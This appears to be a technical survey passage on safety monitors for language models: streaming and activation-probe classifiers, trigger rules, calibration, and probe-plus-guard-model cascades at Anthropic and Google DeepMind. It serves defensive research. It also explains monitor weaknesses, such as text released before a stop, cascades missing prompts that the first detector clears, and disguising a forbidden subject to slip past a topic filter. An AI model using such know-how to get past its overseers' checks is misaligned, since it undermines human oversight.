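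The two checks are also different classification problems. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that an input check has the complete text, while a streaming check has to judge unfinished text. A monitor can still carry information from the first check to the second. The one in *AERIC* (2026) stores a summary of the prompt's activations before decoding and uses it at every later step.

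Some published results for prompt classification don't apply to a check that runs before the model generates its first token. SingProbe's average F1 on prompts was 0.867, almost the same as GPT-5.1's 0.868. But its scores were averaged over as many as 512 tokens of the reply, so a user could have read much of the answer before the prompt was classified.

### Waiting for a verdict or checking in parallel

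A developer with a slower detector must either delay the text or release some of it unchecked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back one or more chunks of the reply until the guardrail has scanned them. This mode delays the text but is more accurate than the asynchronous alternative.

Microsoft also offers an asynchronous filter, which releases text immediately and checks it in parallel. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the filter's signal can arrive up to about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) after the offending text, which is enough for a short set of instructions.

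Some monitors check larger units of text. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes one that runs as a separate process and looks for errors in a model's reasoning. It reads each step after the model finishes writing it, and interrupts generation if it finds an error. If the server streams the reasoning to the user, the user will already have seen the faulty step by then.

Waiting for a probe to score a single token takes about one decode step, but many guardrails trigger only after several high scores, which makes the delay longer. Suppose a rule needs 40 tokens of harmful text to trigger. If the server releases tokens as it checks them, an attacker can read most of that passage before the reply stops. If the server always holds back the latest 40 tokens, the attacker sees none of the passage, but at 50 tokens per second every user waits an extra 0.8 seconds for the first word. After that,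 the text arrives at normal speed.

### What the guardrail does after a flag

| Action | What a wrongly flagged user loses | What an attacker may still get |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse before the first token | The whole answer | Nothing from this request |
| Stop mid-response | The rest of the answer | Text released before the stop |
| Rewrite or steer the reply | Possibly some accuracy or detail | Harmful content that survives the change |
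| Switch to another model | Some time and possibly quality | The other model's answer |
| Escalate to a guard model | A short wait, if the guard model clears the exchange | The answer, if the guard model misses the attack |
| Log for later review | Some privacy | The whole answer |

Anthropic documents the first, second and fourth of these actions for its classifiers, without limiting the rules to classifiers that read activations. In Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a stopped response ends with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as "cyber". The customer's application then has to remove or rephrase the flagged turn, or clear the conversation, or it will keep getting refusals. A user can therefore lose a long conversation, as well as an answer, to one false flag. The refusal also arrives as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only error rates won't notice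 a rise in false flags.

A wrongly flagged customer may also have to pay. When Anthropic blocks a request before any output, it charges only if the flag comes from its classifiers for biology, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) or frontier language model development. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says these categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. If a classifier stops a reply midway, the customer pays for the output up to that point, according to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*.

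Switching models is gentler, because the user usually still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* recommends it for several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's own apps switch automatically by default. If users turn this off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model (*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*). The second model can't reuse the first one's prompt cache, so it has to process the conversation from the beginning. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a credit that offsets the extra charge for customers who build their own retry.

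A guardrail can also try to repair the reply. *SecReason* (2026) does this for insecure code by applying rules to the text. When a rule detects a vulnerability in code the model drafts during its reasoning, the system inserts a warning into the stream and lets the model continue, so that it can correct the draft. A false alarm adds some tokens but doesn't end the response.

With access to the activations, a developer can intervene more directly. Shu, Li and Xue (2026), in *Stop Early, Spend Less*, built a prototype around the probe they had trained on Chinese exchanges. It changes the activation $h$ when the monitor triggers:

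$$h \leftarrow h-\beta\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Here $w$ is the weight vector of a linear probe, and $\beta$ sets the size of the change. The subtraction lowers the probe's score and is meant to steer the model towards a safer continuation. The paper describes early results as promising but gives no measurements. A lower score doesn't by itself show that the text became safer.

Another option is to generate several continuations and drop the risky ones. Ant Group's researchers first tested whether SingProbe could predict which replies would turn harmful. They took 500 prompts, each with the harmless opening of a reply, and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations became unsafe in the group with the lowest SingProbe scores at the end of the opening, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. Stopping every reply in the highest-scoring group would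 therefore cut off more harmless continuations than harmful ones.

They then simulated dropping branches. The model wrote 24 passages of 64 tokens from each of 16 openings that could lead to safe or unsafe text, then continued each passage eight times. A guard model judged whether the continuations were unsafe. Dropping the half of the passages with the highest SingProbe scores reduced the share of unsafe continuations from about 76% to 53%, and dropping 90% still left about 22% unsafe. A wrongly flagged user would only get a different continuation, but the server has to generate text that it then discards.

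### Trigger rules in a live monitor

Shu and colleagues ran their probe inside vLLM while DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, wrote replies of up to 1,024 tokens. They used their hand-designed MLP on layer 21 because they had not yet tested in vLLM the better design from their automated search. A hook, a function that runs whenever vLLM computes a chosen layer, passes that layer's activation to the probe. One call takes at most 0.6 milliseconds on an A100 GPU.

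The monitor combines the token scores into a running score, for example with a moving average or a window maximum, and then applies one of five trigger rules. The table shows when each rule triggers for an invented series of running scores (3, 1, 5, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3) and a threshold of 2.

| Rule | Condition in this example | Triggers at score |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | One score above the threshold | 1 |
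| Budget | The excess over the threshold adds up to 4 | 3 |
| Cumulative | Three scores above the threshold in total | 4 |
| Leaky counter | A count reaches 3, rising by 1 for each high score and falling by 1 for each low one | 7 |
| Consecutive | Three high scores in a row | 8 |

A cumulative count never falls, so a long harmless reply can collect enough high scores to trigger the monitor. A leaky counter reduces this risk, but may trigger too late when the scores on a harmful passage fluctuate. The monitor can also apply a higher threshold during a warm-up period at the start of the reply, to prevent false alarms from the model's reasoning before its answer.

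For production, Shu and colleagues recommend checking every second token with no warm-up period, using the maximum over a window of 10 as the running score, and stopping the reply once the running score has been above 2 at 20 checks in total. Since this rule needs at least 20 checks, it can't stop a reply before about the 40th token. If the window holds the ten latest scores, a single score above 2 keeps the running score above 2 for ten checks, so two such scores at least ten checks apart are enough to stop the reply.

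### Calibration by replaying logged scores

Shu and colleagues chose the probe's settings from logged scores, because testing each combination in a new live run would be slow. They ran the model and probe once on each dataset and logged the score of every token. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, labelled the replies. The researchers then replayed the logs through about 20,000 combinations of running score, trigger rule, threshold, warm-up and checking interval, and kept the combination with the highest F1. The replay took less than a minute and needed no GPU.

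Replaying logged responses can calibrate a monitor that only stops a response, because the monitor doesn't change the text before the stop. Its scores up to that point are the same as in a live run. Replay can't calibrate a guardrail that steers or rewrites the response, because every token after the intervention could be different.

When it checked every second token, the monitor reached an F1 of 0.899 on the researchers' own Chinese dataset. It scored 0.792 on CSSBench, a collection of Chinese adversarial prompts, and 0.750 on BeaverTails, which is in English. These scores measure agreement with the guard model's labels. They are probably optimistic, because Shu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each dataset and reported the best result.

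On the researchers' own dataset, the monitor interrupted about 92% of unsafe responses within the first 20% of their tokens. The rest were mostly obfuscated text, in which the harmful content became clear only near the end.

A monitor that stops a reply early may be reacting to the request rather than to harmful text in the reply, in which case it might also interrupt a reply that is about to refuse. Ant Group's researchers built SingStreamBench to test for this. Its core set has 210 manually checked examples, including safe refusals of harmful requests and replies that turn harmful only after a long harmless opening.

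Token-level AUROC is high when a detector gives tokens low scores before the harm begins and high scores afterwards. SingProbe averaged 0.948 across two versions of SingStreamBench and another dataset, compared with 0.899 for the best streaming guard model. The same study reproduced *PlugGuard*, a detector trained to stop a reply once it turns harmful. PlugGuard ranked whole replies slightly better than SingProbe (0.991 against 0.989) but was worse at locating the harm within them (0.919). A developer who plans to stop replies midway therefore needs to measure timing separately from whole-reply performance.

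Monitors that read text can also stop replies early. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained one that reached an F1 above 0.95, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, after reading on average the first 18% of a reply. The main advantage of reading the base model's activations instead is that it needs much less compute.

### Accuracy and latency against guard models

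Shu and colleagues measured this advantage on the 1,000 human-labelled English examples from BeaverTails that they also used to test the probe's accuracy. They fed the existing replies token by token to the probe and to two 8-billion-parameter guard models, one that reads the complete reply afterwards and one that reads it as a stream.

| | Probe, default threshold | Probe, recalibrated | Guard model, afterwards | Guard model, streaming |
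|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.795 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| Added latency | about 0.1 ms | about 0.1 ms | 450–600 ms | 40–54 ms |
| Added memory | 8 MB | 8 MB | 14–16 GB | 14–16 GB |

Recalibrating the probe for this task, an option not available for the guard models, raised the share of unsafe replies caught from 35% to 79% but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 93% to 80%. These figures imply that the probe wrongly flagged about 13 of the 500 safe replies in the test (about 3%) at the default threshold and about 99 (about 20%) after recalibration. A 20% false positive rate is far too high for stopping replies in a consumer product.

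Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false flags than BeaverTails, where many of the safe replies answer provocative questions. SingProbe flagged an average of 0.01% of the replies its larger base model wrote to five sets of maths, coding and general questions. That test may be too easy, since few of the questions come close to a forbidden subject.

SingProbe's average F1 was 0.873 on ready-made replies from eight safety benchmarks, but 0.645 when the larger base model wrote its own replies to prompts from three benchmarks. Most of the new replies were safe, so even a few false flags lowered F1 considerably. The other three detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.60. With a smaller base model, SingProbe scored lowest of the four, at 0.473. Each detector was scored against a majority vote of the other three, so these scores measure agreement among detectors, which may share some mistakes.

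The added latency of 0.1 milliseconds comes from a test with short replies. Shu and colleagues report about 0.6 billion extra operations per request, which is enough for a probe of this size to process only about 70 tokens. At the upper limit of 0.6 milliseconds per call, 500 calls during a long reply would add 0.3 seconds, which would be hard to notice when spread over the whole reply.

### How often to check

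Shu and colleagues also varied how often the monitor runs the probe. Checking every second token instead of every token changed F1 by less than one percentage point on all three datasets and roughly halved the false positives on two of them. Checking every fifth token lowered F1 by a further 2 to 6 points. When the monitor checked every hundredth token, it caught only 19% to 27% of unsafe replies, although at least 70% of its flags were still correct.

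The unsafe passages in these datasets were mostly 10 to 100 tokens long. The monitor checks a 20-token passage ten times if it runs on every second token and four times if it runs on every fifth. If it runs on every 100th token, there is a one in five chance that it checks the passage at all. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context and tend to have similar scores, so skipping every second token loses little information. It also gives stray peaks fewer chances to cause a false alarm, which may explain the improvement in precision.

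Shu and colleagues ran a new search for settings at each scoring interval, and the losses would have been greater if they hadn't. For example, if the detector scores only every 100th token, a rule that requires 20 high scores needs about 2,000 tokens to trigger, nearly twice the length of the longest reply in the test.

Skipping tokens saves little compute here, because the MLP adds only about 0.05% to the base model's work. The interval matters more when each check takes a lot of compute. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes a defence that evaluates the text so far with a second, safety-enhanced model at a random 20% of decode steps. If any check indicates harm, the defence stops the reply and returns a fixed refusal.

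### Who can read the activations

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can read the model's activations, but it may need extra software. The standard version of vLLM doesn't give access to the necessary internal states, so *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in that does. Ant Group has released versions of SingProbe for 29 open models, with integrations for vLLM and SGLang.

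Customers who use a closed model through an API receive text and perhaps a refusal code, but no activations, so they can't add an activation probe to enforce their own policies. The provider can run one, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic do.

One alternative is to run a small open model on the same text and attach a probe to it. *LLM Safety From Within* builds its detector, SIREN, from the internal representations of such a model. Meyoyan and Del Corro's results suggest that a small model can be enough for checking prompts. Without training on ToxicChat, their best probe on Llama-3.2-3B reached an F1 of 0.729 on that dataset, compared with 0.683 for GPT-4 and 0.614 for OpenAI's moderation service. The probe only has to classify the prompt, so this result doesn't depend on which model would have answered.

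The operator then has to run another model. At 3 billion parameters, it needs about 6 billion operations per token and about 6 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. This is still less compute and memory than a larger guard model needs, and the model doesn't have to generate any text. But like a small guard model, it may miss an attack in a cipher that only the closed model can decode. The operator also can't tell from the small model's activations whether the closed model is about to refuse or comply.

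A guardrail framework can connect such a detector to the application. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework for adding programmable checks around a language model, lets developers register their own Python functions and call them from input and output checks. One of these functions could send the text to the small model and return the probe's result. The framework passes text to the function, so it doesn't by itself give access to a closed model's activations.

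Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which also contain some information about what the model is about to do. FriendliAI's *ProbGuard 0.6b* estimates the risk of an unsafe continuation from these probabilities while the model writes. The estimates depend on the base model, its tokenizer and its sampling settings, and most of the testing was in English. For high-risk applications, FriendliAI recommends combining the detector with a check of the response.

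## Cascades that combine a probe with a guard model

A probe that blocks requests by itself needs a very low false positive rate, and many probes miss a large share of attacks at thresholds that strict. In a cascade, the probe can have a higher false positive rate because it screens all traffic and a guard model then reads only the exchanges that look suspicious. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published such cascades, which differ in how much the probe decides without the guard model.

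### Why a probe that escalates can raise more false alarms

Suppose the probe flags a share $f_1$ of harmless exchanges, and the guard model flags a share $f_2$ of the harmless exchanges it receives. If the system refuses only when both of them flag, the share of harmless traffic it refuses is

$$f_1 \times f_2 .$$

With $f_1=5\%$ and $f_2=1\%$, the cascade refuses 0.05% of requests, a hundredth of what the probe would refuse on its own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares passing flagged requests to the guard model to escalating a request to a manager.

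The guard model will probably have a higher error rate on escalated exchanges than on ordinary traffic, because the probe escalates the difficult ones. For example, a guard model might wrongly flag 0.1% of all harmless traffic. If all those mistakes fall within the 5% that the probe escalates, the guard model wrongly flags 2% of the harmless exchanges it receives. The cascade then refuses 0.1% of harmless traffic, the same share as if the guard model ran on everything.

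However, the cascade misses more attacks than the guard model would alone. If the probe escalates 98% of attacks and the guard model catches 90% of those, the cascade catches about 88%. A better guard model can't catch the 2% it never receives, so developers set the probe's threshold low. Before they used probes, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two text classifiers. They set the smaller one to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers), and accepted that it also sent about 10% of ordinary traffic to the larger one.

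A low threshold helps only against attacks that resemble the ones used to set it. In their 2025 study of classifiers that need little compute, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker gets the weaker detector to score a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the stronger one. A first detector that is slightly worse on ordinary test data could therefore give an attacker a large advantage.

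### What two stages cost

The average cost of checking an exchange is

$$C = C_{\text{first}} + f\,C_{\text{second}},$$

where $f$ is the share of harmless traffic that the first detector escalates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues leave attacks out of this formula because they assume that attacks are a negligible part of real traffic.

One study tested several low-compute detectors in front of a classifier as large as the base model. A linear probe with a moving average, or a single retrained layer, cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. The retrained layer was generally more accurate, but the probe did best when the whole system had to use less than 5% as much compute as the base model.

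In some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this happened because the two detectors make different mistakes, so the first-stage detector cleared many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged. With a high threshold for escalation, the cascade could do worse than the first-stage detector alone, because it treated every prompt it didn't escalate as harmless.

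The study suggested two refinements that later systems use. Anthropic's production cascade includes the probe's score in the final decision, and Google DeepMind's uses the probe alone to decide clear cases, both harmful and harmless.

### Anthropic's production cascade

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It handles an exchange as follows.

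1. A linear probe reads Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout the exchange and keeps a running score.
2. If the score stays below the probe's threshold, the reply continues and no other classifier runs.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The text classifier judges the prompt and reply together and returns its own logit.
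5. The system combines the two logits and refuses if the result is too high:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

For example, if the probe scores one exchange +2 and the classifier scores it −4, the final score is −0.7. If the probe scores another exchange +6 and the classifier again gives −4, the final score is +1.5. With a threshold of 0, the system would allow the first exchange and refuse the second. In a cascade where the classifier alone makes the final decision, both would pass.

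The weights are nearly equal, but each detector's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. If the classifier's logits vary over a range twice as wide as the probe's, the classifier has more effect on the result. A developer who replaces either detector should therefore check the scale of the new detector's scores and recalibrate the final threshold.

Adding a second classifier also adds ways for the system to fail. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks. If the text classifier stops responding, for instance, letting every escalated exchange through would remove the protection, while refusing them all would block 5.5% of traffic, about 110 times the normal refusal rate.

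### Rebuilding the eightfold saving

Anthropic compared this design with three earlier ones. The table gives compute relative to the oldest, which used separate classifiers for prompts and replies.

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
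| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier cost more because a model the size of Haiku read the replies as well as the prompts. The cascade of two text classifiers reduced the cost by running a smaller model first. Let $c$ be the cost of running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic. The smaller model costs about a third as much and escalates about 10% of traffic, so this cascade costs

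$$\frac{c}{3} + 0.10\,c \approx 0.43\,c .$$

The small model accounts for 77% of this total, so a second classifier that used less compute would have saved little. The researchers needed a way to screen everything with less compute. A linear probe uses almost none, so the cascade with a probe uses about $0.055\,c$, roughly an eighth of $0.43\,c$. This agrees with the reported fall from 27.8 to 3.5.

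The reported figures also show how much the probe contributed to the larger saving of about 43 times between the exchange classifier (150) and the final system (3.5). Both cascades imply that $c$ is about 64 on the table's scale. Moving from the old exchange classifier to the Haiku 4.5 classifier would thus have cut the cost about 2.3 times without any cascade. Running that classifier on 5.5% of traffic cuts it another 18 times. (This split is approximate. Cunningham and colleagues credit the newer classifier with a threefold reduction, which would put $c$ at 50.)

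The calculation assumes that escalated exchanges are average in length. A long reply gives the probe more chances to exceed its threshold, so the classifier may have to read more than 5.5% of the text. An operator should therefore measure the share of tokens that the probe escalates as well as the share of exchanges.

Anthropic estimates that the full system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4, whereas its first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the compute of the model they protected. These percentages depend on the size of the protected model, so the same Haiku classifier would add proportionally more to a smaller one.

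### What a month of shadow deployment measured

Anthropic ran the cascade as a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system scores live traffic and logs its decisions but doesn't act on them, so the developer can see how often it would have refused real requests.

The probe escalated 5.5% of queries, and the final score cleared about 99% of those, so the cascade flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal. Refusing every query that the probe escalated would have led to 110 times as many refusals.

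The 0.05% includes any real attacks that the cascade caught, so wrongly flagged queries make up at most 0.05% of traffic. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the cascade missed. Shadow deployment also can't show whether attackers would change their prompts after a refusal, or whether ordinary users would rephrase their questions and try again, because users never see a refusal.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first classifiers. But in the paper's own comparison, Anthropic's later implementation of that older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the two systems in between refused less than the cascade with a probe did. These systems protected different models at different times, so small differences between their rates mean little. The probe's clear benefit was lower compute use, while refusals stayed about as rare as before.

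### Why averaging the two scores helps

Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the logits from pairs of detectors and tested each pair on their collection of human-written jailbreaks. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Adding the smaller text classifier to the Haiku 4.5 classifier helped only modestly, although it takes more compute than adding the probe.

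Averaging helps most when two detectors make different mistakes. If both scores have the same spread $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

Averaging the two detectors' scores halves the variance if the scores are uncorrelated and changes nothing if their correlation is 1. The next table shows the effect for two invented detectors whose scores on attacks each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A score below 0 counts as a miss.

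| | Standard deviation | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 2.00 | 6.7% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.9 | 1.95 | 6.2% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.5 | 1.73 | 4.2% |
| Average of two, correlation 0 | 1.41 | 1.7% |

Among the real detectors, Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two detectors rank the same exchanges, was lower between the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier than between the two text classifiers. The probe may pick up different signals because it reads Claude Sonnet 4's internal states, while each text classifier processes the words with its own network. The training data can't explain the difference, because all three detectors learned from the same kind of data.

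The rank correlation compares how the two detectors rank all exchanges, including those that both judge correctly. Two good detectors should agree somewhat because some exchanges are more harmful than others. The lower correlation is therefore indirect evidence that the probe and the classifier make different errors. The combined detector's better results are more direct evidence.

Those results are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the weights for each pair to minimise attack success on the test set. This probably made little difference for the probe paired with the Haiku 4.5 classifier, since equal weights were already close to the best.

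The researchers then turned this pair into a cascade that ran the classifier only when the probe's score was high enough. On the same collection of jailbreaks, the cascade beat the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. The classifier accounts for nearly all the compute, so it must have done only about 1% of its usual work. In production, it had to check 5.5% of traffic, and the resulting saving of about 18 times is the better guide for an operator's budget.

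### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade for prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. It checks only the prompt, using their rolling attention probe and a second Gemini model with instructions to act as a classifier. The cascade has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if the probe's score is at most } \tau_1\\ \text{Gemini's verdict} & \text{if it lies between } \tau_1 \text{ and } \tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if it is at least } \tau_2 .\end{cases}$$

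This cascade uses the probe's verdict when the probe's score is very high or very low, and Gemini's verdict otherwise. The Gemini classifier returns only a yes or no, so there is no second score to average with the probe's. Unlike Anthropic's system, which runs a second check before every refusal, this one can flag a prompt on the probe's score alone. That saves calls to Gemini on obvious attacks, but Gemini can't correct a false alarm when the probe's score is very high.

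To judge the result with one number, the researchers use a weighted average of error rates on several datasets:

$$E=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 5 for missed attacks, 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The researchers chose these weights because they want almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic but accept occasional ones on prompts that look like attacks.

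Suppose there is one dataset of each kind. A detector that misses 10% of attacks and flags 10% of the security questions and 0.5% of ordinary prompts has a weighted error of

$$\frac{5\times10+2\times10+50\times0.5}{57}\approx1.7\%.$$

If a lower threshold halves the misses to 5% but raises false alarms on ordinary prompts to 1.5%, the weighted error rises to 2.1%, even with no change on the security questions. A developer who weights these errors differently could therefore prefer a different cascade.

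### Choosing which prompts to defer

A simple approach is to defer an input to the guard model whenever its probe score falls within a fixed distance of the probe's usual threshold. Kramár and colleagues instead choose the upper and lower thresholds for deferral independently, because the probe may be more reliable at one end of its score range than at the other.

The method starts with a system that sends every prompt to Gemini. It then gradually lets the probe decide the prompts with the lowest probe scores, which it labels harmless, and those with the highest, which it labels harmful. Each step takes prompts from whichever end adds the least error per Gemini call saved. For example, if moving the next 100 low-scoring prompts to the probe would add 0.01 percentage points to the weighted error, and moving the next 100 high-scoring prompts would add 0.05, the low-scoring ones go first. Some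 steps reduce the error because the probe is right where Gemini is wrong, so the cascade can have a lower error than Gemini alone.

An operator could meet an exact budget by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds for each prompt, but an attacker could then resubmit a request until it gets the more lenient pair. The setting with the lowest error doesn't require this random choice.

At that setting, the cascade had a lower weighted error than the probe alone (2.64%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone (2.04%). The paper reports that the cascade deferred 8% of prompts to Flash in its main comparison, but about 3% in an appendix. If all prompts cost the same to check, deferring only these shares would cut the cost of running Flash by a factor of about 12 or 33, respectively.

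The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If Flash costs the same to run on every prompt, a cascade that cheap could send it only about 2% of prompts. The fiftyfold saving therefore probably comes from a cheaper setting than the one with the lowest error.

Cascades that deferred prompts to Flash beat those that deferred to the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though Pro's cost excluded its reasoning tokens. With either model, deferring more prompts reduced error only up to a point, after which error rose.

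The 95% error bars for most cascade settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution in ranking them. For the probe, the error bars show how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 probes and again kept the best, while for Gemini they show the uncertainty from a limited test set. The researchers chose the best settings from a sweep plotted on the test data, which they consider unproblematic because they varied only one parameter.

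The cascade's error bars rest on an approximation as well. To combine the two sources of uncertainty, the researchers treat the cascade's error as a mixture of the two detectors' errors:

$$E_{\text{cascade}} \approx (1-f)\,E_{\text{probe}} + f\,E_{\text{Gemini}} .$$

With 8% deferred, the formula gives 2.59%, higher than the error of Flash alone. The formula treats the deferred prompts as typical, but a cascade defers the ones the probe is most likely to get wrong. The error bars are therefore only a rough guide to how certain the improvement is.

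### Screening for a topic instead of an attack

OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, describe a two-stage system. A fast classifier first checks whether content is related to biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then examines the content that is.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first stage looks for | Content about biology | Jailbreak attempts | Requests for help with cyberattacks |
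| Low score | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Middle score | No separate range | No separate range | Gemini decides |
| High score | A second classifier decides | Weighted average of both scores decides | Flagged without a second check |

A topic filter has to escalate a student's homework on cell division along with a request for a pathogen, so the guard model's workload depends on what users ask about. If 20% of a service's traffic concerns biology, a perfect topic filter escalates all of that 20%, even if few of those users mean harm. At a company that sells software to laboratories, it might escalate nearly everything.

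A topic filter doesn't have to recognise bad intent. An attacker who wraps a question about a pathogen in a friendly story still triggers it if the subject remains recognisable. To evade the filter, the attacker has to hide the subject itself, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", which worked against Anthropic's older reply classifier. A developer could also use an activation probe as a topic filter by training it on topic labels instead of harm labels.

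### What developers document about deployed models

Cunningham and colleagues give the most detailed account of a deployed system, the cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes deployed in Gemini, but they don't say that the deployed design is the two-threshold cascade.

There is less evidence about newer Claude models. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 use the same general arrangement, in which a probe screens internal activations across all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a trained language model classifier. The safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same work on compiled programs. NeuralTrust describes Anthropic's system second-hand and doesn't give an escalation or refusal rate.

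The Hacker News (2026) reports that requests flagged by Claude Fable 5's classifiers are sent to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused. Because this disrupts the user less than a refusal, the developer can accept more false alarms at the final stage too. The article describes the classifiers as separate AI systems and doesn't mention activations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, documents such a choice of threshold. Because of the model's stronger cyber capabilities, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless or borderline uses. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. (Anthropic now lists Fable 5.2 as the current version.)

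In an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic also reports that it expanded its "probe detections" to cover signs of high-risk behaviour. It is unclear from that phrase alone whether these detectors read activations.

The 0.05% refusal rate therefore applies to Sonnet 4.5 with classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber classifiers have to separate attacks from a much larger volume of similar legitimate work, so their refusal rate could be considerably higher.

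## Reading activations inside a serving engine

A linear probe needs so little computation that a cascade can run it on every exchange. But the probe needs activations from the middle of a forward pass, and the simplest way to read them disables one of the serving engine's most important optimisations.

### Why an ordinary hook slows generation

A GPU runs a forward pass as a long series of small programs called kernels, each of which might do one matrix multiplication or normalisation. By default, the CPU runs the model's Python code and launches the kernels one by one. During decode, each kernel has little work because the model processes only one new token per request, so launching a kernel can take longer than running it. If a decode step has 400 kernels that each take 10 microseconds to launch and 5 to run, the step takes about 4 milliseconds and the GPU is idle for half of that time.

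A CUDA graph removes most of this delay. As *Foundry* (2026) explains, the engine first runs an ordinary forward pass in a capture mode, which records every kernel launch and how the kernels depend on one another. From then on, the engine launches the whole recording with one call. The step in the example would take little more than 2 milliseconds. The gain is smaller with large batches, because each kernel runs longer and the CPU has time to launch the next one meanwhile.

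Developers usually read activations with a forward hook, a Python function that PyTorch runs. Replaying a CUDA graph runs no Python, so the hook doesn't fire, and the developer has to turn graphs off for the whole engine. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes sample vLLM code that turns graphs off with one setting, then saves an activation from layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to a file.

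In tests by *ProbeX*, an open-source project that runs linear safety probes in vLLM and SGLang, turning off CUDA graphs increased the time per output token by 194% in vLLM and 76% in SGLang when handling one request at a time. These figures come from the developer and haven't been peer reviewed. The project covers Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B on A100 and H100 GPUs, but its summary doesn't specify which model or GPU the figures are for.

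Serving one request at a time is close to the worst case for overhead. *vLLM-Lens*, a hook-based plug-in on a UK government GitHub account, was only about 20% slower than plain vLLM when its developers tested it on 1,000 prompts, reading one layer of OPT-30B on a single GPU. vLLM processes such a workload in large batches, which probably hid most of the launch time. A chat service has to handle both cases, since its batches shrink when traffic is light.

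### vLLM's built-in extraction

vLLM has had its own way of extracting hidden states since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes how it reuses machinery for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. Some draft models take the main model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a route for passing them on. The extraction works as follows.

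1. The operator chooses the layers, and vLLM sets up a dummy draft model.
2. The main model passes the hidden states from those layers to the dummy.
3. The dummy puts them in its own KV cache, so vLLM manages their memory in the same way as ordinary keys and values.
4. A connector, which moves cache data out of the engine, writes them to disk. The response to the request includes the file's location.

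vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* recommends the feature for training draft models, for distillation and for offline analysis. The first version saved only the prompt's hidden states and held up the engine while writing them. The later documentation describes background writes and an option to include the reply. It also requires operators to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts so that they don't delay other requests.

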